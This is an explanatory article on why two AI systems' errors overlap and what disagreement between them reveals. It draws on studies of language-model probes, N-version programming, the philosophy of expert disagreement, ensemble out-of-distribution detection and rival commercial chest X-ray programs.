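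Two probes accepted the same false claim 9.1% of the time. The models' own answers did so 13.3% of the time, after the researchers adjusted them to accept as many claims as the probes did. The probes did better only because they were more accurate, since their errors were at least as correlated as those of the answers (0.28 against 0.25). Disagreement between the probes exposed an average of 39% or 43% of the better probe's errors, depending on the type of probe, and the other probe made the rest of those errors too.

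Pairing models from different developers barely changed shared error on average. With one type of probe, it lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but shared error only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, shared error rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Reducing correlation helped so little because correlation accounted for only about half of the shared error. The rest was the formula's chance overlap, p₁p₂, which depends on accuracy. Shared error varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. Gorbett and colleagues conclude that anyone choosing a second system should measure both its accuracy and how much its errors overlap with the first system's, using cases like those it will handle in practice.

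Kim and colleagues also found that a developer's name is a poor guide to whether two models make the same errors. Besides the 71 models described earlier, they studied 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Comparing two models' answers would not reveal these shared errors. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, were more likely to share them. But in the set of 71, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

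To see what this could mean for job applicants, Kim and colleagues then had 20 language models rate 60 CVs. They simulated firms that each chose one of the models at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. With the language models, about 20% received none. Some of this agreement is legitimate, since several firms may rightly reject the same weak applicant. But an applicant wrongly rejected by one model would have less chance of a different answer elsewhere than the number of firms suggests.

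### Finding shared errors without knowing the answers

Measuring shared error normally requires cases with known answers, which are often lacking once a system is in use. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect part of it without them. They gave each model two claims of which exactly one had to be true, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so two models that each accept both share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is true.

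Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs of claims and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim, so the check shows that shared error is at least 6%, when it is really 10%. The check misses the other 4 pairs because at least one model accepts only the false claim and so doesn't contradict itself.

With the models' answers adjusted as before, the check found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted were false, but the minimum that the check could guarantee was only 2% to 11%. The researchers prove that no method can guarantee a higher minimum from the verdicts alone without further assumptions. The check also requires a system that can answer two opposite questions separately, so it suits a language model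 better than an X-ray program that computes a single score for pneumothorax.

A simpler approach is to review agreements in which one system was barely over its threshold. For one type of probe, the researchers took the claims that both probes accepted and ranked them by the confidence of the less confident probe. Of the least confident tenth, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all the claims that both accepted. A hospital that reviews only disagreements would miss cases like these.

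### How many votes is a panel worth?

Adding more systems is one possible way to make up for this much overlap between two. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from seven companies. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, 100 people also gave answers, and Kohli counted the most common human answer as correct.

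To work out what the panel was worth, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics. If k systems have equally variable errors with an average correlation of ρ̄, the variance of their average error is (1 + (k − 1)ρ̄)/k times that of a single system. For n independent systems it would be 1/n times. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ̄)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6 votes. By the same formula, the two programs in the medical example, with a correlation of 0.4, are worth about 1.4 votes.

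All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%. On the other 681 pairs, where at least one model dissented, the most common answer was right only 63% of the time, so disagreement was a useful sign that a case was hard, though it didn't show which model was right. Across all 1,000 pairs, majority voting was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best single model beat majority voting by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, but finding out which model is best requires cases with known answers.

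Here too, two models from the same company had only slightly more similar errors than two from different companies, and the three most similar pairs were all between models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

Kohli tested whether the models shared errors simply because some sentences were hard, by grouping the sentences according to how much people had disagreed about them. Difficulty measured this way explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent errors, or 14% with finer groups. The test may understate the role of difficulty, because the sentences that are hard for people may not be the ones that are hard for language models.

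When 100 people split almost evenly on a sentence, a model that chooses the less popular answer is counted as making an error, but its reading may be defensible. Yet even on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 votes. By comparison, Kohli estimates that ten human answers were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. Kohli drew each answer from the pooled responses instead of following particular people, so the estimate is only a rough guide to a real human panel.

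### The precedent in ordinary software

Engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program to the same specification, and a computer compares the results. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the idea dates from 1978 but remained expensive until language models made it cheap to produce many versions. Knight and Leveson describe how the Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, the movable surfaces on the wings. If the outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and the crew relied on backup procedures, so there was no need to know which program had failed.

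Other engineers proposed a riskier use of agreement: testing critical software by running two versions on many inputs and accepting every output on which they matched. This would save the work of finding the correct outputs, but it is safe only if the versions rarely make the same mistake. Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment showed that engineers could not assume this, because separately written programs failed together about ten times as often as would be expected if their failures were independent.

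Their detailed results show how poor a check a second program can be. Version 8, written at the University of Virginia, failed 323 of the million tests, and version 20, written at the University of California, Irvine, failed 936. If their failures were independent, both versions would be expected to fail on fewer than one of the same tests, but version 20 failed all 323 tests that version 8 failed. Every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so the faults can't be explained by students at one university learning the same habits.

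About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may be partly responsible, because it may catch mistakes peculiar to one programmer more easily than subtle ones that many people make. If so, validation could make systems more accurate while increasing the proportion of their remaining errors that are shared. This would fit Kim and colleagues' finding that more accurate language models make more similar errors, although neither study establishes the cause.

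Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misdescribed their work. They had originally concluded only that a set of programs may be less reliable than the assumption of independence suggests, not that the method never works. They also warned that their result came from one small program and might not hold for others.

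It is even harder to show that two very reliable systems fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. For example, if two programs each fail once in 10,000 runs, independence predicts that both will fail together once in 100 million runs, and checking that would take several hundred million runs.

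Medical validations have the same problem even when the systems are less accurate, because most patients don't have the disease. If two programs each miss 10% of 21 pneumothorax cases, the expected number of shared misses is about 0.2 if their errors are independent and about 1 if the correlation is 0.4. A hospital couldn't tell these apart from 21 cases. With 200 cases, the expected numbers would be about 2 and 9, which is enough to start to distinguish them.

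### How can a non-expert choose between experts?

When two programs disagree about an X-ray that a doctor can't read well enough to judge herself, she has to decide how far to trust each one. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers the human version of this problem, in which a layperson must choose between two experts who disagree about something she can't judge. He discusses five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, the opinions of other experts, ratings and credentials, signs of bias, and track records.

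Arguments can help even a listener who doesn't understand the technical details. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more. But Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. A language model may also seem better informed than it is because its explanation is fluent, while an X-ray program that only marks part of an image provides no argument to assess.

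Bias is often easier for an outsider to detect. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A hospital likewise has reason to trust a maker's own test of its program less than an independent one.

Counting how many other experts agree raises the problem of shared error again. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first when he is right than when he is wrong. Followers who repeat whatever a guru believes add no evidence, however many there are. Someone who copies the guru only 40% of the time also adds none if she is just as likely to copy him when he is wrong as when he is right. In the medical example, B confirmed 88% of A's correct flags and 46% of A's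 false alarms, so B's agreement was still some evidence that a flag was correct.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions does not hold in general and that his formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. A follower could add evidence through her reasons for choosing that guru. Suppose company B licensed A's neural network after comparing it with nine others. B's product would give the same verdict as A's on every patient, so its agreement would add no evidence about a particular X-ray. But B's choice would still be some evidence that the network was good.

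Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence available to a layperson, who cannot check an expert's claims when they are made but can sometimes check them later. Few people can predict an eclipse, for example, but anyone in the right place on the day can see whether it happens. A hospital can use later CT scans to find out which program was right. The most useful record is how often patients turned out to have the disease when A flagged them and B did not, because that is the doctor's situation. This record takes a long time to collect, however. In the example with correlated errors, 10,000 patients would produce about 1,090 splits, of which only 19 would involve someone with the disease.

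*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that laypeople can reliably settle disagreements between experts by assessing the experts. This is a serious worry when the experts are people, whose past judgments may be few or hard to compare. It is less serious for software, because a hospital can run both programs on thousands of old cases whose answers it now knows.

### Should equals who disagree move toward each other?

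Philosophers have also asked what two equally competent people should do when they have the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) defends the equal weight view, on which each person should give the other's conclusion as much weight as their own. Elga calls two people peers if, supposing that they disagree, each is equally likely to be mistaken. The calculation at the start of this section shows that two yes-or-no systems with the same error rate meet this definition over their disagreements as a whole.

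He imagines two friends who watch a long series of horse races and sometimes disagree about which horse won. If one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right in each disagreement, then after many races she would conclude that she was the better judge, without learning a single official result. But their disagreements alone cannot be evidence of that. A hospital would make the same mistake if it sided with program A whenever A and B disagreed, then counted those disagreements as errors by B.

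Under the equal weight view, one side of a disagreement can still be more likely to be right, because Elga says that a person should also consider the circumstances. If she knows that her friend thinks poorly in hot weather, she can give the friend's opinion less weight on a hot day. In an example from Christensen, two friends divide a restaurant bill, and one gets a share of $28 while the other gets $280. The first can reasonably trust her own answer, because a wildly implausible result is more likely to be a mistake. For the two medical programs, the relevant circumstance is which one flagged the patient. The programs may be peers overall, but when they disagree, the patient in the example has a 1.8% chance of disease rather than 50%.

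The view also doesn't always require people to average their probabilities, as Elga points out. In the medical example, a flag from either program alone means a 7.5% chance of disease, but flags from both mean 13%, even when their errors are correlated. Averaging the two 7.5% figures would give 7.5% and miss the evidence the second flag adds.

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly rejects the equal weight view because it can make the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose two people study the same evidence, and one gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.8 while the other gives it 0.2. The equal weight view would move both to 0.5. But if the evidence supports 0.2, Kelly argues, the person who read it correctly should not have to move as far as the person who misread it. He thinks their beliefs should depend on all their evidence, including both the original material and the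 fact that they disagree.

He also describes two people who misread evidence that supports a probability of 0.3, one arriving at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. If they compare notes and settle on 0.8, their shared opinion would be reasonable on the equal weight view, even though neither had good grounds for their original estimate. Studies of language models find shared errors of this kind, which moving closer together doesn't correct.

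The dispute remains open. Weatherson observes that able philosophers disagree about the equal weight view itself. By the view's own standard, its supporters should perhaps be less confident of it. But Kelly accepts that someone who knows only the two opinions, 0.8 and 0.2, and not the evidence behind them could reasonably settle on 0.5. He says the same of two equally reliable thermometers that give different readings.

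A doctor who cannot interpret the X-ray is in much the same position as this outsider, except that she also knows how common the disease is and how often each kind of verdict is wrong, and she should use those figures. A radiologist can look at the image himself. If he sees a clear line at the edge of the lung, one program's failure to detect it is a reason to check again, but he need not treat the question as undecided just because the two programs have equally good records.

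## Does disagreement show that a case lies outside what was validated?

When two models that did well in testing disagree about a patient, the reason may be that he is unlike the patients in their tests. The argument is that such models must agree about most cases of the kinds tested but need not agree about other kinds, so a disagreement is a sign that the case is of some other kind.

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) give a strict version of this argument in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*. They consider the set of inputs to which a model's training generalizes. This set can be wider than the training data, since a well-built model may handle images from a scanner that the data didn't include. If several models share this set but disagree on a group of new cases, the group must lie outside it.

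Both steps are weaker when applied to one patient. Accurate programs only tend to agree on familiar cases, because they still make some errors they don't share. The second step shows that models may differ on unfamiliar cases, but they may also make the same error, as two programs would if both relied on a chest drain.

Disagreement is better evidence about what the training data covered than about the validated range, because training data shape a model's answers, while validation only screens out models that do badly. A program trained on thousands of patients lying face down might give steady answers about them even if its maker's test set contained none.

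Whether disagreement shows that a case lies outside what was validated depends on how often programs disagree on each kind of case. Suppose 2% of a hospital's patients are unfamiliar, meaning they lie outside what was validated, and two programs disagree on 30% of those patients but on only 4% of the rest. Among 10,000 patients, the programs disagree on 60 of the 200 unfamiliar ones and on 392 of the 9,800 familiar ones. A disagreement therefore raises the probability that a patient is unfamiliar from 2% to 13%. That is evidence, but 87% of the disagreements still involve familiar patients, and the programs agree on 140 of the 200 unfamiliar ones.

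### Turning disagreement into a score

Researchers have mostly studied such rates with deep ensembles rather than rival products. A deep ensemble is often five or ten networks that, like the retinal models, differ only in their random seed. Each network estimates a probability for the same input. The average of these estimates is the prediction, and how much they differ is the disagreement score.

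The usual score is mutual information, which builds on entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. For a yes-or-no question with probability p of yes, entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 1 at a probability of 50% and 0 when the answer is certain. Then

mutual information = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

The table works this out for four sets of predictions that a patient has a pneumothorax.

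| Predictions | Average prediction | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Half 95%, half 5% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| One 45%, one 35% | 40% | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| One 99%, one 60% | 79.5% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.21 |

The first two rows have the same average, so a doctor who saw only the average couldn't tell them apart. In the first row, every model gives the patient even odds, and mutual information is zero. In the second, every model is nearly certain, but half contradict the other half. The average entropy is meant to capture noise, and mutual information to capture lack of knowledge.

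The other two rows show that comparing verdicts alone can hide how much the models disagree. With a threshold of 40%, the models at 45% and 35% reach different verdicts, although they barely disagree. The models at 99% and 60% both flag the patient, but their mutual information is about 27 times as high.

Before using this formula, a hospital with two commercial products would have to convert each score into a frequency using data from past patients, because the products may be calibrated differently.

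### Training models to disagree

Copies of a network trained only for accuracy may happen to agree about a strange case. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore built a test, the Detectron, that trains models to disagree.

The test starts from the program already in use and a small batch of new cases without known answers. It trains another model of the same type to get the original training cases right and, as a lower priority, to contradict the program on the new ones. With 50 new cases, each contradiction counts only 1/51 as much as a training case, so contradicting the program on all 50 counts for less than getting one more training case right. A second model is then trained to contradict the program on the cases where the first one failed, and so on for up to five models. If the new cases are familiar, the training data largely determines the answers, so the models can contradict few of them.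 If the cases are unfamiliar, the models can change their answers with little loss of accuracy on the training cases.

The result is the share of the batch on which at least one model contradicts the program. To know whether that share is unusual, the researchers repeat the procedure on 100 batches of the same size from the familiar population. The test raises an alarm if the share is higher in the new batch than in 95% of the familiar batches, which keeps false alarms to about 5%.

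When microscope slides came from hospitals outside the training data, the Detectron detected the change in 97% of trials with ten slides. Counting conflicting labels in an ordinary deep ensemble detected it in 10% of trials with ten slides, barely above the false alarm rate, and in 13% with 50. Other changes were harder to detect. With heart disease records from different countries' health systems, the Detectron detected the change in 24% of trials with ten patients and 82% with 50. A variant that used entropy instead of counting contradictions detected it in 45% and 100% of trials, respectively.

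The test needs a batch because a flexible model can often learn to contradict a program about any single case. If the models could contradict the program on 20% of familiar cases, one contradiction would be unremarkable. Eight contradictions among ten familiar patients would happen less than once in 10,000 batches, if the cases were independent. Long training makes the problem worse. In the researchers' experiment, models that trained for too long learned to contradict the program on nearly everything, familiar or not, and the difference between the two batches disappeared.

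The Detectron could therefore help a maker check the first 20 patients from a new scanner, but a doctor can't use it to tell whether a single patient is unlike those in the training data. It also requires the training data and procedure, which a hospital that buys a program rarely has. Ginsberg and colleagues worry that if an alarm leads a maker to keep its program out of a hospital, that hospital's patients may receive worse care. They would rather makers collect more varied data than use the test as an excuse not to.

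### From adults to newborns

An ensemble's score applies to individual patients. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, tested it on hospital records. They trained models to predict whether a patient would die, using 44 measurements, such as vital signs and laboratory results, from 40,406 adult admissions to intensive care. They gave the models records of 4,490 other adults and 5,357 newborns.

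A useful score should be higher for newborns, who were absent from the models' training data. The researchers measured this with the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen newborn scores higher than a randomly chosen adult. It is 1 when the score separates the two groups perfectly and 0.5 when the score is no better than guessing. Mutual information in a five-model ensemble reached 0.752, compared with 0.701 for a score based only on the confidence of the averaged prediction. A Bayesian neural network, which predicts using many random draws from a range of plausible weights, reached 0.802.

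So the ensemble was right about three times in four, for patients who differ from adults about as much as human patients can. Mutual information was 2.3 times as high for newborns as for adults on average, but many adults scored higher than many newborns. The researchers had made the task harder by replacing each newborn's age and weight with adult averages before the test. In an ordinary hospital, checking the date of birth would have separated the two groups perfectly.

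### Splits on familiar cases, agreement on strange ones

Part of the overlap comes from borderline patients. In the same experiment, estimates varied most for patients near the dividing line between predicted survival and predicted death, among both adults and newborns. This is a problem for the doctor because borderline patients are also the most likely to get split verdicts.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the problem is fundamental. A classifier's uncertainty is about which label to choose. It does not measure whether the input resembles the training data, and training does not require the classifier to learn this. A network that distinguishes cats from dogs may label an aeroplane a dog with high confidence if the aeroplane has the features that separate dogs from cats.

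Experiments with image classifiers show that a model can be uncertain about familiar images and confident about unfamiliar ones. Some photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection for training classifiers, contain several objects and so have more than one reasonable label, which makes classifiers unsure about them. When these photographs were compared with unfamiliar images, classifiers were more uncertain about the unfamiliar image only about 60% of the time. Networks were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which were absent from the training categories, as about ordinary photographs. Across 14 models, thresholds that let through 95% of familiar images also let through more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

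Those tests used the confidence of single models, so they don't settle what happens with disagreement between models. Li and colleagues argue against ensembles on different grounds. As a model trains on more familiar data, the range of plausible parameters narrows, and the plausible versions of the model become more alike. They then disagree less on all inputs, including those that remain just as unfamiliar as before. Li and colleagues showed this with a simple classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, which got worse at detecting unfamiliar images as its training set grew.

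That classifier was a single layer on top of a fixed network, and enough familiar data can determine all the parameters of such a small model. Large networks are often underspecified, and more data of the same kind need not make them agree on other kinds. The ten retinal models that agreed on images from familiar cameras still diverged on images from a new one. The argument does show that models may disagree little because their training set was large rather than because the case is familiar, so a lack of disagreement is weak evidence that a case lies within what was validated.

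How a developer builds the models also affects whether borderline cases raise the score. Toure and Stephens deliberately mislabeled some training images, which should increase noise but not lack of knowledge. When they trained the whole network as a Bayesian model, mutual information rose by at most 0.04% for each 1% increase in measured noise. When they instead kept a ready-made network fixed and trained only its final layer, it rose by 0.7% to 1.8%. Many developers adapt ready-made networks this way because it requires less training, and in such systems a high score may only mean that the labels were unreliable.

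Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando prove two limits on an ensemble's disagreement score in *Position* (a 2026 paper on predictive uncertainty, not the one about language-model agents). The score can't exceed the logarithm of the number of models, which for five models is log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, however strange the input is. It also can't exceed the logarithm of the number of possible answers, which is 1 bit for a yes-or-no question. Two programs reach 1 bit when one gives "yes" a probability of 100% and the other gives it 0%. For a diagnosis like pneumothorax, adding more programs would therefore make the estimate steadier but would not raise the limit. If a mildly unusual image and a meaningless one both reach the limit, the score can't distinguish them.

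They also ran five models on a mixture of familiar photographs and unfamiliar pictures of house numbers. Mutual information was not systematically higher for the house numbers than for the photographs, and the images with high uncertainty were a mixture of the two.

### Where ensembles do well

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) obtained much better results in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*. They trained ensembles on the same collection of small photographs and tested them on three sets of unfamiliar images. Mutual information scored 0.86 to 0.87, where guessing gives 0.5. A version that counts disagreement only when models prefer different labels scored 0.76 to 0.78. Much of the useful information is therefore in each model's confidence, which a hospital discards if it compares only flags.

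One of those three sets was the house numbers that Aldomà and colleagues used, and the score on it was 0.87. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different comparisons. Most familiar photographs are easy, so a randomly chosen one will usually cause less disagreement than a house number. Aldomà and colleagues looked closely at the images with high uncertainty, where a house number is mixed in with the hardest familiar photographs. The doctor faces this second comparison because she already has a split. She needs to distinguish an unfamiliar patient from the familiar patients who also cause splits, and a benchmark score that includes thousands of easy cases overstates how well she could do that.

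Hofman and colleagues accept part of the criticism. They note that the results depend on which unfamiliar images a researcher chooses, and don't present mutual information as the best score for every kind of unfamiliar image. They mainly argue that different tasks need different scores. They recommend total uncertainty, which includes noise, for deciding which answers to withhold, because a borderline case can be as likely to produce an error as an unfamiliar one.

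*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) supports that division with a larger comparison of many methods on ImageNet, including ensembles of ten networks. The ensembles clearly beat a single network at recognising images far from the training data, such as textures and wildlife photographs. But for choosing which predictions to withhold, the single network's own confidence was highly competitive. A second opinion may therefore help a hospital less than it expects in finding results that are likely to be wrong. An ensemble is a reasonable tool for detecting changes in the patient population, and researchers have already used one to monitor a commercial product that reads brain scans.

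### A second language model's surprise

Researchers can measure disagreement between language models without asking the second model for its own answer. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) give the first model's answer to the second model and record the probability the second model assigns to each token, or piece of text. If the first model answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, a second model that assigns a high probability to "1941" will assign a low one to "1942".

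The score is the inverse of the typical probability across the answer:

surprise = exp(−average of log p over the tokens in the answer)

The score is 2 if the second model gives every token a probability of 50%, and 100 if it gives every token a probability of 1%.

This measure is meant to catch confident errors, which a model's own uncertainty can't reveal. Gorbett and Jana tested 15 pairs of models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The second model's surprise was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty. The second model didn't have to be much larger. When Qwen checked answers from OLMo, a model of similar size, the figure for surprise was 90%, while OLMo's own uncertainty was no better than guessing.

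Comparing the two models' answers worked about as well as surprise on MMLU and far better on arithmetic problems, where it scored 0.90 against 0.62. Surprise takes less computation, because the second model only has to read the answer once instead of writing its own. But when Qwen checked Mistral's answers to trivia questions, surprise scored 0.42, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own uncertainty scored 0.85. The researchers attribute such failures to gaps in knowledge that the two models share.

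All of these models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the figures may not carry over to the much larger models in use today. A surprising answer also doesn't imply that the question is unfamiliar, since one model may have picked up a misconception about a familiar subject. And two models may agree on an obscure subject because they make the same plausible mistake.

### Checking why two programs split

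The hospital can't tell from a split alone what caused it, so it has to investigate. The easiest check is still to run both programs again on identical data, which can expose a difference in the original inputs or show that a program's answer varies from run to run. This variation matters most for language models, which often choose their words partly at random. Suppose two models would each answer "yes" to a question in 60% of runs. If their runs are independent, they will contradict each other 48% of the time, even though they behave identically. Ten runs of each would show this, while a single run of each could look like a split.

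The next thing to check is the image. Blurring and pixelation made fifty classifiers with nearly equal records perform very differently, and a tilted or badly exposed X-ray might have a similar effect. A technician can often retake the X-ray. If both programs agree on a clean image, the disagreement came from the first image rather than the man's chest. If they still disagree, the hospital has ruled out poor image quality as the explanation.

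A score close to the threshold helps identify a borderline case. The two programs use different scales, so the hospital should compare each score with that program's own threshold and then check how often the programs disagreed on past patients in the same position. Suppose they had disagreed on 40% of patients whose scores were both close to the thresholds, but on only 0.5% of patients whose scores were both far from them. Disagreement in the first group would need no special explanation, while in the second it would be a good reason to suspect that the patient is unfamiliar or that the programs define the finding differently. However, a score near the threshold doesn't prove that a patient is familiar, because the newborns' records could score there too.

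The hospital has to compare the patient with those in the validation to find out whether he is unfamiliar. Much of this takes no machine learning, because age, position, type of scanner and view of the chest are usually on record and the hospital can check them against the groups in the maker's validation report. If someone had used the intensive care models on a newborn, this check would have caught the mistake at once.

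Some differences appear only in the image. To look for these, developers can use the numbers the network computes just before its final answer. A common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, is how far a new image's numbers lie from the average for familiar images, relative to how much familiar images normally vary in that direction. Li and colleagues found two weaknesses in this approach. First, the network may not have learned the features that make an image strange. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The distance ranked a dog as stranger than a familiar image only 54% of the time, because the training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats. Second, many of the numbers may be irrelevant to what makes an image strange. Keeping only the most useful ones improved detection by more than ten percentage points on average, but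 the best choice for one kind of strange image was worse for others, and nobody knows in advance which kind will appear.

Another approach is to build a separate model of what inputs normally look like. Aldomà and colleagues argue in *Position* that safety requires an estimate of how likely the input is alongside the prediction. In their experiment, adding the true probability of each input made it much easier to pick out the predictions to discard. But that probability is unknown in practice, and they acknowledge that models built to estimate it sometimes assign a higher probability to strange images than to familiar ones.

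A hospital that keeps its own validation images can use distance more modestly. It can retrieve the 100 or so validated patients whose records and images are most similar to the man's, and have a radiologist confirm the resemblance. If it can't find that many similar patients, his case lies outside the validated range, whatever the programs' scores are. If it finds enough, it can use their known diagnoses to count how often each program was right when the two disagreed.

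## What happens when medical AI products disagree about a patient?

*AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection*, a radiology news report from AuntMinnie, says there are more than 300 AI products for radiology, but researchers have rarely run rival products on the same patients. Ahmed Maiter and colleagues at Sheffield Teaching Hospitals did so in a study published in *Radiology* in May 2026, the source of Hall's figures for seven lung-cancer programs. They ran all seven programs on the chest X-rays of 5,235 adults whose family doctors had referred them for any reason. Every program carried the CE mark required to sell a medical device in the European Union. Of the patients, 72 (1.4%) had a confirmed lung cancer that was visible on the X-ray.

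The least sensitive program found 15 of the 72 cancers (20.8%) and the most sensitive found 56 (77.8%). Specificity ranged from 58.9% to 98.4%. The radiologists who originally reported the images found 43 of the cancers; three programs found more and four found fewer. Each program raised between 10 and 2,039 more false alarms than the radiologists. If every extra false alarm had led to a CT scan, the extra scans would have cost the hospital between about £1,200 and £244,000, depending on the program.

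The programs' positive predictive values ranged from 1.5% to 28.4%. Since 1.4% of the patients had a visible cancer, a flag from the program with the lowest value barely changed a patient's probability of having one.

EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models* reports that the programs also tended to flag different people. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.24, on a scale where 1 means they always agree and 0 means they agree only as often as they would by chance.

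### Thresholds or models?

A low kappa doesn't prove that the models assess patients differently. For two programs, the statistic is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two programs compute identical scores, but one flags the top 2% of patients and the other the top 42%. They agree on 60% of patients. Random flagging at those rates would produce agreement on about 58% (0.02 × 0.42 + 0.98 × 0.58), so kappa is only about 0.05, even though the programs rank every patient in the same order.

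The area under the ROC curve measures how well a program's scores separate patients with cancer from those without. It is better for comparing the models themselves because it doesn't depend on where the threshold is set. Six of the seven programs supplied the scores needed to calculate it. The areas ranged from 0.80 to 0.94, and nine of the 15 possible pairs differed significantly, so some models separated the two groups better than others.

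A rough calculation suggests that thresholds mattered about as much as the models themselves. The calculation assumes that the scores of patients with and without cancer follow two bell curves of equal width. At a specificity of 90%, a program with an area under the curve of 0.94 would find 82% of cancers, while one with an area of 0.80 would find 46%. That gap is due entirely to the models. Moving the better program's threshold across the range of specificities in the study would change the share of cancers it finds from 52% to 98%. A hospital could close this second gap by changing the settings, if the maker allows it, but it would need a better model to close the first.

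Maiter and colleagues attribute the variation to the models because they saw similar patterns in all 5,235 patients and in the 72 with cancer. That is a good reason to think the rarity of cancer didn't cause the variation, but thresholds still could have, because they affect both groups.

Two models with the same area under the curve can perform differently at the threshold in use. Bahl (2026), in *Breast Imaging in Focus*, describes a Swedish study of 20,187 mammograms that included two programs from the same company. Transpara Detection looks for cancer that is already present, and Transpara Risk estimates the risk of cancer in the near future. Both had an area of 0.92 for detection. But when the researchers set both to the 70.7% sensitivity that two radiologists achieve together, the risk program wrongly flagged 6% of cancer-free examinations and the detection program flagged 2.9%.

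The researchers also looked at interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after a clear mammogram. At a specificity of 90%, the risk program found 49.8% of them and the detection program found 41%. The published overlap implies that the two disagreed on about 13% of these cancers, and the risk program found most of those. Both programs missed 47.9%, compared with about 30% if their misses had been independent. Reviewing only the cases where the programs disagreed would therefore have left most of the missed cancers undiscovered.

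Some of the disagreement in the Sheffield study came from how the programs named their findings. Makers use different categories, which the researchers had to standardize before comparing the programs. In one case, an 86-year-old woman's X-ray showed a classic sign of lung cancer. Three programs found nothing. Another outlined the right area but labelled it as the collapse of a lung segment, and nothing else in its output suggested cancer. Whether a doctor ordered a CT scan might have depended on whether they looked at the outline or read only the label. In an editorial published with the study, Cornelia Schaefer-Prokop and Steven Schalekamp argue that researchers should analyse how and why products differ, as well as how much.

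The study used old cases from one centre and one X-ray system. With 72 cancers, the 95% confidence intervals for sensitivity run from about 13% to 32% for the least sensitive program and from 67% to 86% for the most sensitive. Chance can't explain the difference between those two, but it could explain smaller differences between the programs in the middle. The study tested the programs without radiologists, so it doesn't show what radiologists would have done with seven conflicting opinions, or with a single wrong one.

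### Two programs in a Swiss hospital

Other products have agreed more often. Bosbach, Schoeni and colleagues, in *Novel Artificial Intelligence Chest X-ray Diagnostics*, ran two commercial programs on the same 279 routine X-ray examinations at a Swiss university hospital. The programs were AZmed's Rayvolve and Gleamer's ChestView, which was also among the seven products in Sheffield. Each program covered only some of the seven findings that radiologists reported, and the two had only pleural effusion and consolidation (fluid or other material filling the air spaces of the lung) in common.

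| Finding | Both flag | Only Rayvolve flags | Only ChestView flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | 85 | 43 | 7 | 144 |
| Pleural effusion | 83 | 34 | 4 | 158 |

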